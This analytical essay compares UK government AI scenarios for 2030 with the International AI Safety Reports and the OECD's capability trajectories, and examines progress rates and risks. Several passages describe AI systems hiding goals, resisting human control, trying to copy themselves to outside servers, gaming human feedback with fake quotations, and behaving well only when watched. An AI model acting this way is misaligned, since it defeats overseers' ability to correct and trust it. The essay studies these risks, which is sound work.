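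The two middle scenarios differ mostly in their economics. In Augmented Growth, people still check most of AI's work, new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the AI most users rely on, and employers replace staff on a large scale. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and UK unemployment rises to recession levels. AI generally behaves as intended in both scenarios.

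### Even the slow scenarios include a lot of progress

The Government Office for Science sets the ends of each scale relative to the present and to what it thinks is plausible by 2030. Even systems with a capability score of 1 would therefore be, in its words, "substantially more capable than those available today".

The reference point moved a long way between the two sets of scenarios. When GO-Science turned the Wild West scenario into Open Frontier, it lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 to show that progress had slowed. Yet AI can do far more in the new version. It can run cyberattacks lasting weeks, whereas in the old one it cloned voices and made convincing videos. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that GO-Science now expects less from AI.

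The AI Disappoints scenario changed even more. GO-Science renamed it Slow Burn because it no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. It points out that companies could find new uses for existing models even if the models don't improve radically.

As a result, the 2026 set has no scenario in which progress stops. In both slow scenarios, it slows only after 2028. The set therefore omits the view that current methods are already close to their limits, and officials can't use it to examine which risks would remain if AI never got any better.

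The slow trajectory is also arguably too slow for the date it gives. GO-Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures the tasks AI can complete on its own by how long they would take a skilled person. The length of software tasks that models complete with about 50% success rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These figures imply a doubling roughly every three months, but GO-Science also cites a slower long-run estimate of about seven months. Even at the slower rate, the length would reach one working month by spring 2028 and about two by the end of that year. If progress slowed only after that, AI would already be well beyond the tasks of a few days that GO-Science describes.

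Part of the gap arises because METR measures whether AI can complete a task half the time, which is much easier than completing it reliably. METR's software tasks are also tidier than most real work. GO-Science mentions both limits and says that its trajectories don't extrapolate from any single benchmark. But its figure of a few days covers fields such as software, where the METR results are most relevant. That figure would fit better with a slowdown that began in 2026 or 2027.

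### Can very capable AI be safe?

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) included a scenario with top capability and a good safety score in its 2023 set, but in its 2026 set the only scenario with top capability has the worst possible security score.

In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, one of the UK government's scenarios for 2030, a large company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the system passes all the agreed checks. The people who evaluate it can't tell whether the results reflect how it really behaves, or whether it recognises the tests and hides something. They also worry that it could evade its safeguards or rewrite its own code. The old score of 4 out of 5 was probably too generous, because nobody in the scenario can confirm that the system is safe.

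In the Take-Off scenario, the leading system has picked up goals during training that lead it to resist human control, and its developers haven't noticed. It hides this skilfully, so incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but under the pressure of an arms race, people dismiss the concerns and give it control of critical systems. The main difference from the Knife's Edge scenario is that GO-Science tells the reader what the system is hiding. Much of the evidence would look the same to the people living through either scenario, who would have a system that seems to work, some worrying signs and no reliable test.

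GO-Science says the lower score better reflects the scenario's themes. It also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI, which already had a safety score of 1, into Take-Off because the two overlapped. That made room for Augmented Growth, which it added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The new set is more balanced at middle levels of AI capability, but it no longer includes a scenario that combines the most capable AI with a good safety score.

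GO-Science leaves open whether people would lose control of AI if progress takes off, though someone who reads only its 2026 scenarios could easily conclude that they would. In its review of the evidence, it says that existing methods of alignment, which means getting AI to act reliably as its operators intend, may turn out to be adequate, and that AI might even absorb human values from its training data. But it also says that no known method reliably aligns today's models, and that companies may be investing over 100 times as much in making AI more capable as in aligning it. It therefore expects AI to reach human-level abilities in dangerous fields such as hacking before there are robust solutions to alignment. These are good reasons to include an unsafe take-off in the scenarios, but they don't justify leaving out a safer one.

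According to the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the experts at the 2023 workshops thought high capability fitted best with poor safety, because safety work and regulation tend to lag behind, especially when capability improves quickly. They thought low capability also fitted with poor safety, because a great variety of weaker systems would be hard to regulate and easy to misuse. In 2026, GO-Science kept the first link but reversed the second, pairing low capability with higher security, although its explanation is still mostly about how misuse could grow anyway.

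The scenarios don't follow this pattern closely. Average security is 3 when progress slows, 4.5 when it continues and 1 when it takes off. Security is highest when progress continues because developers in those scenarios have made real advances in safety. In Augmented Growth, they make these advances in response to dangerous accidents and misuse. It is not obvious why similar warnings would not help on the way to Take-Off.

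GO-Science attributes this to the arms race between the United States and China, in which both sides neglect safety. This is plausible, but Transformation Economy also has the lowest score for cooperation, yet it gets 4 for security. Its low cooperation score comes more from countries depending on foreign AI than from an arms race, so the two cases aren't quite alike. Still, the comparison shows that GO-Science doesn't think poor cooperation always makes AI unsafe.

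Because the scenarios are set in 2030, AI can reach the top score only if it improves extremely fast, which is when safety work lags most. If the same abilities arrived in 2045 after steady progress, researchers would have much longer to learn how to control them. Take-Off therefore illustrates the danger of a sudden acceleration more than the danger of very capable AI in general.

The scenarios would be more useful to the officials who plan with them if they included one in which the most capable AI was safer. AI that always obeyed its owners could still put most people out of work or give a few companies enormous power. In Transformation Economy, GO-Science looks beyond 2030 and expects people to lose influence as they delegate more decisions, even if the systems remain secure, but it doesn't develop this idea into a scenario.

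The Department of Health and Social Care's use of the scenarios makes the gap more noticeable. The department assumed advanced AI and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, in which security falls from 5 and 4 to 1 as capability rises from 3 to 5. It left out Open Frontier, the only scenario in which weaker AI gets badly out of control.

### What happens if the government does nothing new

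Both sets are "policy-off", meaning GO-Science assumes in every scenario that the UK government takes no new action to shape AI. GO-Science does this so that officials can test a policy against each future, which they couldn't do cleanly if the future already contained one.

The assumption of no new policy makes the scenarios more pessimistic. In 2023 the UK government said it had deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of the experts it consulted thought that reaching one would require new policy. All five scenarios are troubling because GO-Science chose them that way, so they are not evidence that most possible futures are bad.

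The 2023 scenarios from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) assume that the UK government does nothing before 2030 to steer towards a better future, but GO-Science also calls this implausible. A scenario might therefore be right about what would happen without government action, even if GO-Science doesn't expect it to happen.

The harms in the scenarios therefore depend on two conditions. AI has to develop as described, and the government has to do nothing new about it. In symbols, a scenario helps with

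P(harm | this trajectory, no new UK policy)

whereas a minister who wants to know how much danger the country is in needs

P(harm | this trajectory)

To get from the first figure to the second, she would have to estimate what the government is likely to do and how well it would work. The second figure will be lower if good policies are likely, and could be higher if the government is likely to make things worse. GO-Science gives no numbers for either.

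One of the Government Office for Science's main findings in 2026 is that AI could cause serious, "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In 2023, the UK government wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from misaligned, misused or poorly controlled AI, but that many experts thought it highly unlikely. The 2026 finding leaves out the experts' doubts and makes the harm conditional on whether governments intervene.

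The scenarios mention an existential threat only in Take-Off, in the outlook towards 2040, as the most extreme case of what a misaligned system might do to keep or gain power. GO-Science also warns that cyberattacks, dangerous scientific knowledge, systems outside human control and dependence on AI could all cause lesser but significant harm without any dramatic improvement in capability, so this warning applies to much more of the range of scenarios. In Open Frontier, for example, AI does serious damage after progress has slowed. A reader who thinks take-off very unlikely could reasonably set aside the existential threat, but would still have to take the other harms seriously.

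The scenarios can't establish that government intervention would prevent the harm, though the finding also seems to imply it. GO-Science didn't write a second version of each scenario with new policies, so the set doesn't show whether any intervention would have stopped the system in Take-Off from acquiring its hidden goals, or which one would have.

Augmented Growth comes closest to testing the finding, but the assumption of no new policy looks doubtful in that scenario. AI is secure there partly because allies have agreed on shared international safety standards. GO-Science names the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, among those allies. The UK probably couldn't help set up such standards without new action by its government. If the government did act, the scenario with the best security score fits the finding but isn't independent evidence for it.

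In Take-Off, the US government intervenes on a very large scale. It brings the leading American AI companies into a public-private partnership, controls who can use the most advanced systems, and gives its closest allies limited access several months later. It does this to win the race with China, which is also why people ignore warnings about safety. The UK has meanwhile lost much of its influence and can't compete. In this scenario, the most dangerous of the set, the UK would probably have to act early or persuade the US government.

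## The range of progress in the international reports

GO-Science's scenarios combine the pace of AI progress with safety, ownership and geopolitics, while the international reports treat pace separately. Bengio's 2024 and 2025 reports described it with three words, and the 2026 edition drew on four OECD scenarios.

### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid

In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio wrote that different experts supported the possibility of AI capabilities advancing slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. He went further in the full edition of January 2025, writing that both the available evidence and expert opinion support each of the same three speeds, and that policymakers will need to account for all of them.

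Neither edition defines "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid", or gives thresholds between them. "Rapid" is the clearest, because both editions also use it to describe recent progress. In 2019 the most advanced language model, GPT-2, couldn't always count to ten. Five years later the leading models could write short computer programs and score highly in university entrance exams. On the MATH set of maths problems, the best score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later. On a test of software engineering, the top success rate rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024, which Bengio also calls rapid. Presumably "slow" means well below the pace of those years and "extremely rapid" means well above it.

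The period is equally vague, since the 2025 edition refers to "the coming months and years" and sets no end date. If AI improved very quickly for two years and then barely at all for eight, readers could disagree about whether progress had been extremely rapid or slow.

Most of Bengio's evidence is easy to match to one of the three rates of progress, though he doesn't sort it that way himself. The case for slow progress is that current methods have limits that more scale won't remove, or that data, chips, power or money will run short. The case for rapid progress is that scaling has worked so far and developers can probably continue it at the present rate until about 2030.

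The evidence for extremely rapid progress is weaker. Such progress would probably need a conceptual breakthrough, large gains from letting models compute for longer, or a big contribution from AI to AI research. Bengio cites statistical work on past test results suggesting that sudden large jumps are unlikely, though it can't rule them out. He also says that the effect of AI on the pace of AI research has received little study. It is therefore generous to say that the evidence "supports" this speed, since the 2025 edition mostly shows that nobody can exclude such progress.

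Neither edition names or counts the experts who hold each view about the speed of progress. The interim report contrasts experts who expect a slowdown with those who think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely", but these groups can overlap. Someone who gave a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance would belong in both.

The ends of the range are also unclear. In the interim report, Bengio expects more resources and better algorithms to bring at least some further advances, so "slow" probably doesn't include a standstill. At the other end, some researchers think scaling could produce AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, but neither edition says whether or when "extremely rapid" progress would produce such AI.

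### The Chair's note and the Key Updates

In the key findings of the 2025 edition, a dagger marks the sentence that says progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. The dagger refers readers to Bengio's late note on OpenAI's o3 model, where he writes that the o3 results are evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate".

Bengio's main reason was that o3 used a lot of computation on each problem, which suggested that this approach could overcome some earlier limitations. The approach was expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which he took as a sign that researchers were lowering the cost. He also thought the results made it more important to find out how much AI was already speeding up its own development.

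He was careful not to overstate the results. OpenAI had not yet released o3, and the scores were early ones that it had chosen to share. The model beat many human experts on some tests but not all, and there was no public information about how well it handled open-ended work. Part of its lead over older models came from better supporting software and the extra computation rather than from the model itself.

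The note did not change the stated range. The o3 results should have made slow progress look less likely and fast progress more likely, but a list of possibilities without probabilities can't show such a change. A reader who gave the three speeds chances of 40%, 40% and 20% before the results, and 20%, 50% and 30% afterwards, would have changed her mind considerably but could still agree with the original sentence.

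The October 2025 Key Update emphasized reasoning training. If that training kept producing gains, disappointing results from larger training runs alone would not show that overall progress had slowed. The November update dealt with safeguards.

### The OECD's capability indicators

The scenarios that the OECD contributed to the 2026 edition give a more detailed range. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four broad classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper uses information up to October 2025 and gives its authors' views, not the OECD's official ones.

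The scenarios end in 2030 and describe what AI can do by then. They use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which AI researchers and psychologists compare AI with people. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human-level performance. The indicators are still a trial version. The OECD scored the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on every scale.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
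|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

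Metacognition here means a system can check its own reasoning and calibrate its confidence. Robotic intelligence means it can act on its own in the physical world, whereas physical manipulation covers only handling objects.

Hobbs and colleagues chose hypothetical scores for 2030 to illustrate the scenarios. They assumed that the abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, which is why robots lag in all four columns. For each scenario, they also describe two variants with different mixes of abilities, such as "Forgetful AI", which is creative and good at planning but can't retain what it learns.

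### The four scenarios

**Progress stalls.** In this scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, although companies have made them easier to use and built them into more products. They quickly do a range of tasks that would take a person hours, but they need detailed instructions and checking. They still make things up, and they can't really learn from experience. The report compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed increased greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.

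The main evidence for a stall is that larger models may be bringing smaller gains. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model, but accounts from people who worked on it suggest that the extra size helped less than before. Users comparing answers from different systems on a website didn't prefer it to an updated version of GPT-4o, which cost a fifteenth as much per word of output. But GPT-4.5 did substantially better than earlier models on a range of standard tests, and users may judge a system by its tone as well as its skill.

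The report also gives two reasons to doubt this scenario. Some useful new algorithms will probably appear by 2030, and even disappointing returns from scaling should bring some improvement. These are strong objections to the idea that technical limits alone would stop progress completely. A collapse in investment or a change in policy could still stop it, and the report lists both as possible causes.

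**If progress slows**, AI in 2030 is still markedly better than in 2025. It can reason like a researcher about well-structured problems in mathematics and science, and it completes computer tasks that would take a person hours or days. People still have to define the task clearly and review important decisions. The systems remain weak at learning new skills after release, and robots work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses. The historical parallel is antibiotics. Scientists discovered many from the 1940s to the 1960s, then fewer once they had found the easy ones.

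One reason to expect this is the cost of training, since each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about 100 times as much compute as the last, and investors will fund a further step only if they are satisfied with the previous one. Reasoning training may reach a limit even sooner. The compute that developers use for it has been growing about tenfold a year, while the total available for training grows about fourfold. This faster growth can continue only while reasoning training uses a small part of the total, and by one estimate, it will reach the limit in 2026.

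However, the companies seem to expect good returns. Forecasters expected the five biggest-spending US technology companies to make $736 billion of capital investments over 2025 and 2026. But some of that money is for serving existing customers, so it is only partly a bet on better models.

**Progress continues.** In this scenario, AI improves as much in the five years to 2030 as it did in the five years before. It completes many professional projects that would take a person about a month, if the work is entirely digital. People set the overall direction and the limits. The systems learn on the job to some extent, by storing notes, being retrained frequently and considering a lot of text at once. Robots handle some complex tasks outside factories. The scenario is modeled on Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on a chip about every two years for five decades.

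The case for this scenario is that developers can probably keep scaling until about 2030 and recent models kept improving. GPT-5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly on a competition for high-school mathematicians, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. On a test of expert-level science, GPT-5 scored 86% and GPT-4o scored 70%. The case against it is that exams don't test some of the most important weaknesses. Nobody yet knows whether current methods can produce a system that keeps learning, notices when it has gone off track, and solves problems unlike those it trained on.

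In the **Progress accelerates** scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive abilities. It works towards broad goals over any length of time, revises them when circumstances change, and does almost any professional task that people do on a computer. Robots mostly still lag behind people unless developers build them for a particular role. In one variant, artificial general intelligence, AI scores 5 on all nine scales. In another, superintelligence, it exceeds 5 on seven of them. The report compares this scenario with DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

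The evidence on the pace of progress depends largely on how much AI helps to develop better AI. AI wrote an estimated 29% of US programmers' Python code in December 2024. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes many algorithms, tests them and refines the best, has improved some of the algorithms used in AI systems. But controlled trials of coding assistants have had mixed results. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with an assistant completed 26% more tasks in the same time. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own area of expertise were about 20% slower with AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster.

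That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about those of 2028. A more lasting objection is that faster programming doesn't remove the other bottlenecks in research, and that good ideas may become harder to find.

### The calculations behind the scenarios

Each scenario also comes with a projection of METR's measure, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Hobbs and colleagues start from software tasks that would take a person 137 minutes, with a doubling every seven months. They then vary what happens to the doubling:

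| Scenario | Assumption | Software task by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Over 1 month |

The days in this table are longer than they look. Eight doublings of 137 minutes give

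137 × 2⁸ ≈ 35,000 minutes

which is 24 days only if each day has 24 hours. But METR measures working time. At 40 hours a week, 35,000 minutes is nearly 15 weeks of work. In the same way, the "month" at which the authors stop their projections is 43,830 minutes, or more than 18 working weeks. A reader who takes the figures for working days will therefore underestimate how much progress they assume.

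The figures are much lower at the stricter standard of 80% success. GPT-5 could complete 26-minute software tasks with that success rate, and eight doublings would raise this to about 111 hours, or almost three working weeks. The written scenario, in which AI reliably completes projects of about a month, falls between this result and the one at the looser standard.

The accelerating projection has a stranger property. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds

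7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months

Taken literally, the projection implies that in less than six years AI could complete infinitely long tasks. The authors avoid this result by ending the projection at their one-month limit, beyond which they think the measure stops being useful.

They also admit that 10% is a fairly arbitrary choice, and the date depends heavily on it. The date would be 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, 2034 if each took 3% less, and 2037 with no acceleration. Nobody has measured the actual figure, so these calculations show what acceleration would involve but give little reason to expect it by 2030.

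### How the authors judged all four plausible

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research, listed reasons for and against each scenario, and interviewed nine experts. An OECD group of experts on AI futures then reviewed the scenarios. The paper concludes that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". It doesn't define "plausible", but in practice it counts a scenario as plausible if nobody can rule it out. That test is easy to pass for five-year forecasts of a fast-changing technology.

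In the interviews, the experts' expectations for AI performance in 2030 matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades, and some thought progress could halt. The executive summary reports that the experts agreed on the wide range and had little confidence in their predictions, but it leaves out that their expectations fell in the middle. Someone who reads only the summary could easily think that the experts considered a stall at least as likely as continued progress.

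Nine people are too few to support a precise estimate, and they are not independent of the international reports. Seven of them contributed to the 2025 edition, Bengio as Chair and the other six as senior advisers. The authors also thank members of the international report's writing team for their input. This doesn't make the scenarios wrong, but when the 2026 edition relies on the OECD's range, it relies partly on the judgment of people who worked on the previous edition. Its agreement with the OECD is therefore only weak confirmation of the range.

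### The lower and upper ends

The three ranges differ most at the bottom:

| | International reports, 2024 and 2025 | OECD scenarios, February 2026 | UK scenarios, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | The coming months and years | To 2030 | To 2030 |
| Lower end | Slow progress | A plateau near the level of 2025 | A slowdown after 2028, when AI can do expert jobs lasting days |
| Upper end | Extremely rapid progress | AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, or superintelligence | AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

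The upper ends of the OECD and UK GO-Science ranges are close, although the OECD's superintelligence variant goes a little further. At the lower end, AI in GO-Science's slowest scenario is about as capable as AI in the OECD scenario where progress slows. Progress doesn't stall in any of the GO-Science scenarios.

Part of the reason is that the OECD paper uses evidence only up to October 2025, whereas GO-Science could use METR's result of 12 hours for February 2026. That result is already about three times the length that the OECD's stall scenario allows for 2030, so for software the scenario was out of date in the month the paper appeared.

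This rules out a plateau at the 2025 level, but progress could still stop at a higher one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then stops improving. An official planning for a plateau can still use their stall scenario if she raises the starting level.

### Could any outcome contradict the range?

AI in 2030 would fall below the OECD's range only if it were worse than it was in 2025, and it could not exceed the range, because superintelligence has no upper limit. The OECD also says that its four scenarios don't cover every plausible future, so even a result outside all of them would not strictly prove it wrong. Bengio's three speeds are even harder to disprove, because they are not defined and nobody could measure which of them had occurred. The range can hardly be wrong as a prediction of how capable AI will be, so it gives readers very little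 information.

The report claims only that the evidence available in October 2025 did not justify ruling out any scenario. The outcome can't settle whether that claim was right. If progress accelerates, a stall may still have been a reasonable possibility in 2025, just as a fair coin that lands heads could have landed tails. A critic would have to show that the evidence was already strong enough to exclude one of the scenarios. The stall is probably the best one to challenge, because the report also says that new algorithms are likely to bring some progress.

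Some details of the scenarios could also turn out wrong. Physical skills never exceed language or reasoning in any of the four scenarios or their variants, so none of them covers a 2030 in which robots match people but chatbots are no better than in 2025. The projected task lengths are easier to check because they diverge well before 2030, and each new measurement will fit some projections better than others.

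Hobbs and colleagues argue that the range should be wide because AI has changed very quickly and nobody knows whether the causes of recent progress will last. They conclude that governments should consider all the possibilities when they make policy. A narrower range would require confidence about which causes will last, and the experts they interviewed didn't have it. Bengio gave a similar reason in 2024, writing that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

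This is a good argument against false precision, but it doesn't explain why the range depends so little on evidence. AI made much progress between May 2024 and February 2026, yet the lower end of the range moved from slow progress to none. The OECD paper was meant to cover a broad set of futures and did not need to show that a stall had become more likely. If it had also reported which scenarios had gained or lost support since 2024, even without numbers, readers could have learned something from two years of results.

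The range will narrow mainly at its slow end as time passes, because developers rarely lose an ability once they have it. Each model that clearly outperforms the systems of 2025 makes the original plateau scenario less plausible. A slow year would be evidence against the accelerating scenario, but a sudden breakthrough could still come in the remaining years.

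## Which risks depend on further progress

The width of the range of possible progress matters only for risks that depend on progress. In 2023 criminals were already using AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted, and they could continue even if AI never improved again. No AI system that year had the abilities needed to escape human control, so people who worried about that risk were worried about future systems. Most other risks depend partly on further progress.

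The reports don't sort risks this way. The UK government groups them into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Bengio uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and notes that each category contains some harms that have already happened and some that might happen within a few years. Sorted by how much they depend on better AI, the main risks look roughly like this:

| Risk | By early 2025 | What better AI would change | What else matters |
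|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Well established | Little by itself | Where organisations use AI |
| False information | Well established | Fewer errors, but more trust in the answers | Whether people check |
| Fraud and fake content | Common | More convincing fakes | Detection and policing |
| Job losses | Early signs in a few occupations | More kinds of work to automate | How fast employers adopt AI |
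| Cyberattacks | AI helps with parts of an attack | Larger and faster attacks, some without people | How well defenders use AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI gives some instructions and advice | Better plans and more automated laboratories | Materials and practical skill |
| Gradual loss of control | People already delegate some important decisions | Stronger reasons to delegate | Competition, trust and law |
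| Active loss of control | Beyond the abilities of existing systems | The missing abilities | The systems' goals, access and safeguards |

### Harms that were already present

In Annex A, the UK government sorted future risks into eight categories, based on the risks already evident in 2023. Only one, an autonomous model that acts harmfully after people lose control of it, clearly needed abilities that systems lacked at the time. The others, such as misuse by criminals and poor performance, were mostly existing problems that could grow.

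By January 2025, Bengio considered several harms well established, including scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, biased outputs, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy. Researchers had developed ways to reduce these harms, but no combination of methods fully prevented them.

Better AI would make some of these risks worse, but not all. It makes a cloned voice more convincing, which helps fraudsters. But false answers are partly due to weak AI, and a system that makes fewer mistakes should mislead fewer people, provided they still check what it tells them. They may not check, and they are more likely to miss an error if the system is nearly always right. The UK government cites surveys in which many users already overestimated how reliable these systems were.

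Bias depends even less on capability. Models learn it from their training data, and removing race and gender from the data generally doesn't help, because a model can infer them from names, places and other details. The harm depends on what organisations use the model for. Bias does little damage in a model that suggests recipes but can do a lot in one that screens job applicants.

Before any of the reports appeared, people could already barely tell AI-written text from human writing. The UK government describes experiments in which people tried to identify text written by the language model GPT-3. They did better with smaller versions of the model, but with larger ones they were right only about 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Further progress can't make such text much harder to detect, but it could make it more persuasive, for example if AI systems learned from millions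 of conversations which messages work on which people.

### Harms that grow with capability

The UK government describes current and projected AI capabilities separately for cyberattacks and for "dual-use" science, which is research that can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. This shows fairly precisely how it expected progress to change each risk.

In 2023, AI could advise an inexperienced attacker, write persuasive phishing messages, and help experts produce viruses that change to avoid detection. The help was limited because models often made things up. Most projected capabilities are improvements on these. Attacks would become larger and faster as AI replaces human effort, and AI would gather information about targets more accurately. The main new ability would be to carry out whole attacks without human involvement.

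The UK government was less confident about abilities that were further from what already existed. It wrote that AI "will" increase the scale and speed of attacks, that better information gathering was "highly likely", and that autonomous attacks "may" follow. A reader who expects slow progress can therefore reject the last prediction and still accept the first.

Progress also helps defenders, though perhaps later than it helps attackers. The UK government thought that defence might lag in the short term, because finding and repairing weaknesses with AI might take far more capable systems than existed in 2023. If that is right, AI that could attack well but stopped improving before it could repair weaknesses well might be worse for security than AI that kept improving.

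Building biological or chemical weapons depends on much more than AI. Models in 2023 could give scientific instructions tailored to the user, and design and troubleshoot some experiments. The UK government expected later models to have more knowledge, reason better and make more complex plans, and some experts thought that images and video would make the instructions easier to follow. But someone would still have to do the laboratory work, where significant barriers remained. It was also unclear whether AI helped more than a web search, because studies had not controlled for what people could find that way.

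Some of the projected capabilities existed within two years. The International AI Safety Report 2025 reported that researchers had built AI systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own. In another experiment, an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access did. This partly answers the question of whether AI helps more than web searches, but only for writing plans.

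Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It was still hard to judge how much practical obstacles held novices back.

Job losses depend less directly on progress, because employers have to adopt AI before it replaces anyone. In the 2025 edition, Bengio expects gradual effects on wages if AI improves over several decades, and possibly sudden wage cuts within ten years if it soon becomes reliable and autonomous. But earlier automation technologies sometimes took decades to spread, and one study found that only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could take over were worth automating at current costs. AI could therefore become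 extremely capable while employment changes slowly, and even if it stopped improving, it could keep displacing workers for years as it became cheaper.

### The argument about loss of control

The UK government discusses loss of control at more length than any other risk that depends on future abilities. For AI systems to take control from people with catastrophic results, its argument needs four things to be true:

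1. Developers build agents that are capable enough to undermine human control.
2. The agents are disposed to do so.
3. People give them control of important systems, or the agents gain it themselves.
4. Countermeasures fail.

The first condition depends most on progress. In 2023, AI existed almost entirely in software, so it would have had to act by manipulating people or breaking into computers. The UK government describes an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one opinion. In a later survey, they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. Another concern was that a system could keep itself running, copy itself and adapt on the internet without help. No system could do this in 2023, although agents could do some of the tasks involved.

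People could choose to bring about the second condition. Somebody might instruct a system to preserve itself or cause harm, and some people believe that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor. Bengio adds that one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be enough if safeguards were inadequate. He also says there is little evidence about how many people would want to do this.

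The third condition is also largely a human choice, since companies and governments decide what to connect AI to. Capability matters more if a system has to break in or persuade someone to give it access. The fourth depends on both human choices and capability, because people decide how much to spend on countermeasures and a more capable system is harder to contain.

To see how much difference progress makes, suppose that capable agents are certain to arrive, and that each later condition has a 50% chance if the ones before it are met. The chance of all four is then

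1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If capable agents have only a 10% chance of arriving, the overall risk falls to 1.25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how progress can raise a risk tenfold and still leave it fairly unlikely. In practice, progress would also raise the chances of the later steps, because more capable AI would be better at gaining access and defeating safeguards, and its owners would have more reason to trust it with important work.

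### Why a capable system might resist control

Flawed training could also dispose a system to reduce human control. Developers can't write down exactly what they want a model to do, so they rely on feedback, which can reward the wrong behaviour. In one study that Bengio describes, people judged a model's summaries under time pressure. The model learned to write more convincing but less accurate summaries, with fake quotations that the judges took for real.

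An AI system can learn the wrong behavior even from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded one system for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. This kind of mistake could be harder to notice in a more capable system. If the system can tell when people are watching, it might learn to behave well only at those times.

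It isn't clear whether progress makes these problems better or worse. Bengio found mixed evidence in 2025. People find it harder to judge complicated work, and in some settings more capable systems are better at exploiting flaws in feedback. But human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers, and AI can help people to check other AI. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues again reported that more capable systems are better at exploiting flawed feedback, this time without limiting the finding to some settings, though they still called the evidence early.

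Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that sufficiently capable systems would usually resist control. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a system with almost any wrong goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Bengio rightly objects that some of the main mathematical models wrongly assume a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way. He also points out that many of them rely on the idea of a system's "goals", which researchers don't understand well and can't directly observe in general-purpose AI. The argument therefore gives a reason for concern, but it can't establish how likely the behaviour is.

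### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control by delegating important decisions to AI that is too fast, complex or opaque for them to oversee, or by trusting AI so much that they stop overseeing it. Bengio calls this "passive" loss of control, in contrast to the "active" kind, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control.

The UK government argues that this process has already begun. Organisations keep using algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, misdiagnose patients and recommend the wrong prescriptions, because the algorithms are cheaper than people or at least as effective overall. As AI improves, the pressure to delegate grows, and once an economy relies on AI, restoring human control becomes more expensive. The UK government compares this to climate change, which is also hard to stop even though many people can see it happening.

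People could hand over more decisions to AI every year even if it stopped improving, though progress makes this more likely by making delegation more attractive. Researchers have long documented people's tendency to accept automated systems' recommendations without much thought. Competition can also push a company or government to delegate more than it would like, for fear that a rival will get ahead.

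The 2025 International AI Safety Report says much less about gradual handover of control to AI than about active loss of control, and it acknowledges that researchers have studied gradual handover very little. The main text says experts agree that existing systems create no meaningful risk of active loss of control. The executive summary leaves out "active", so someone who reads only the summary could think the agreement also covers gradual handover.

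In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a section on human autonomy. They cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept its answers without enough scrutiny. This evidence doesn't show that society is losing control, but it suggests that one of the causes of such a loss is already present.

### How close existing systems were

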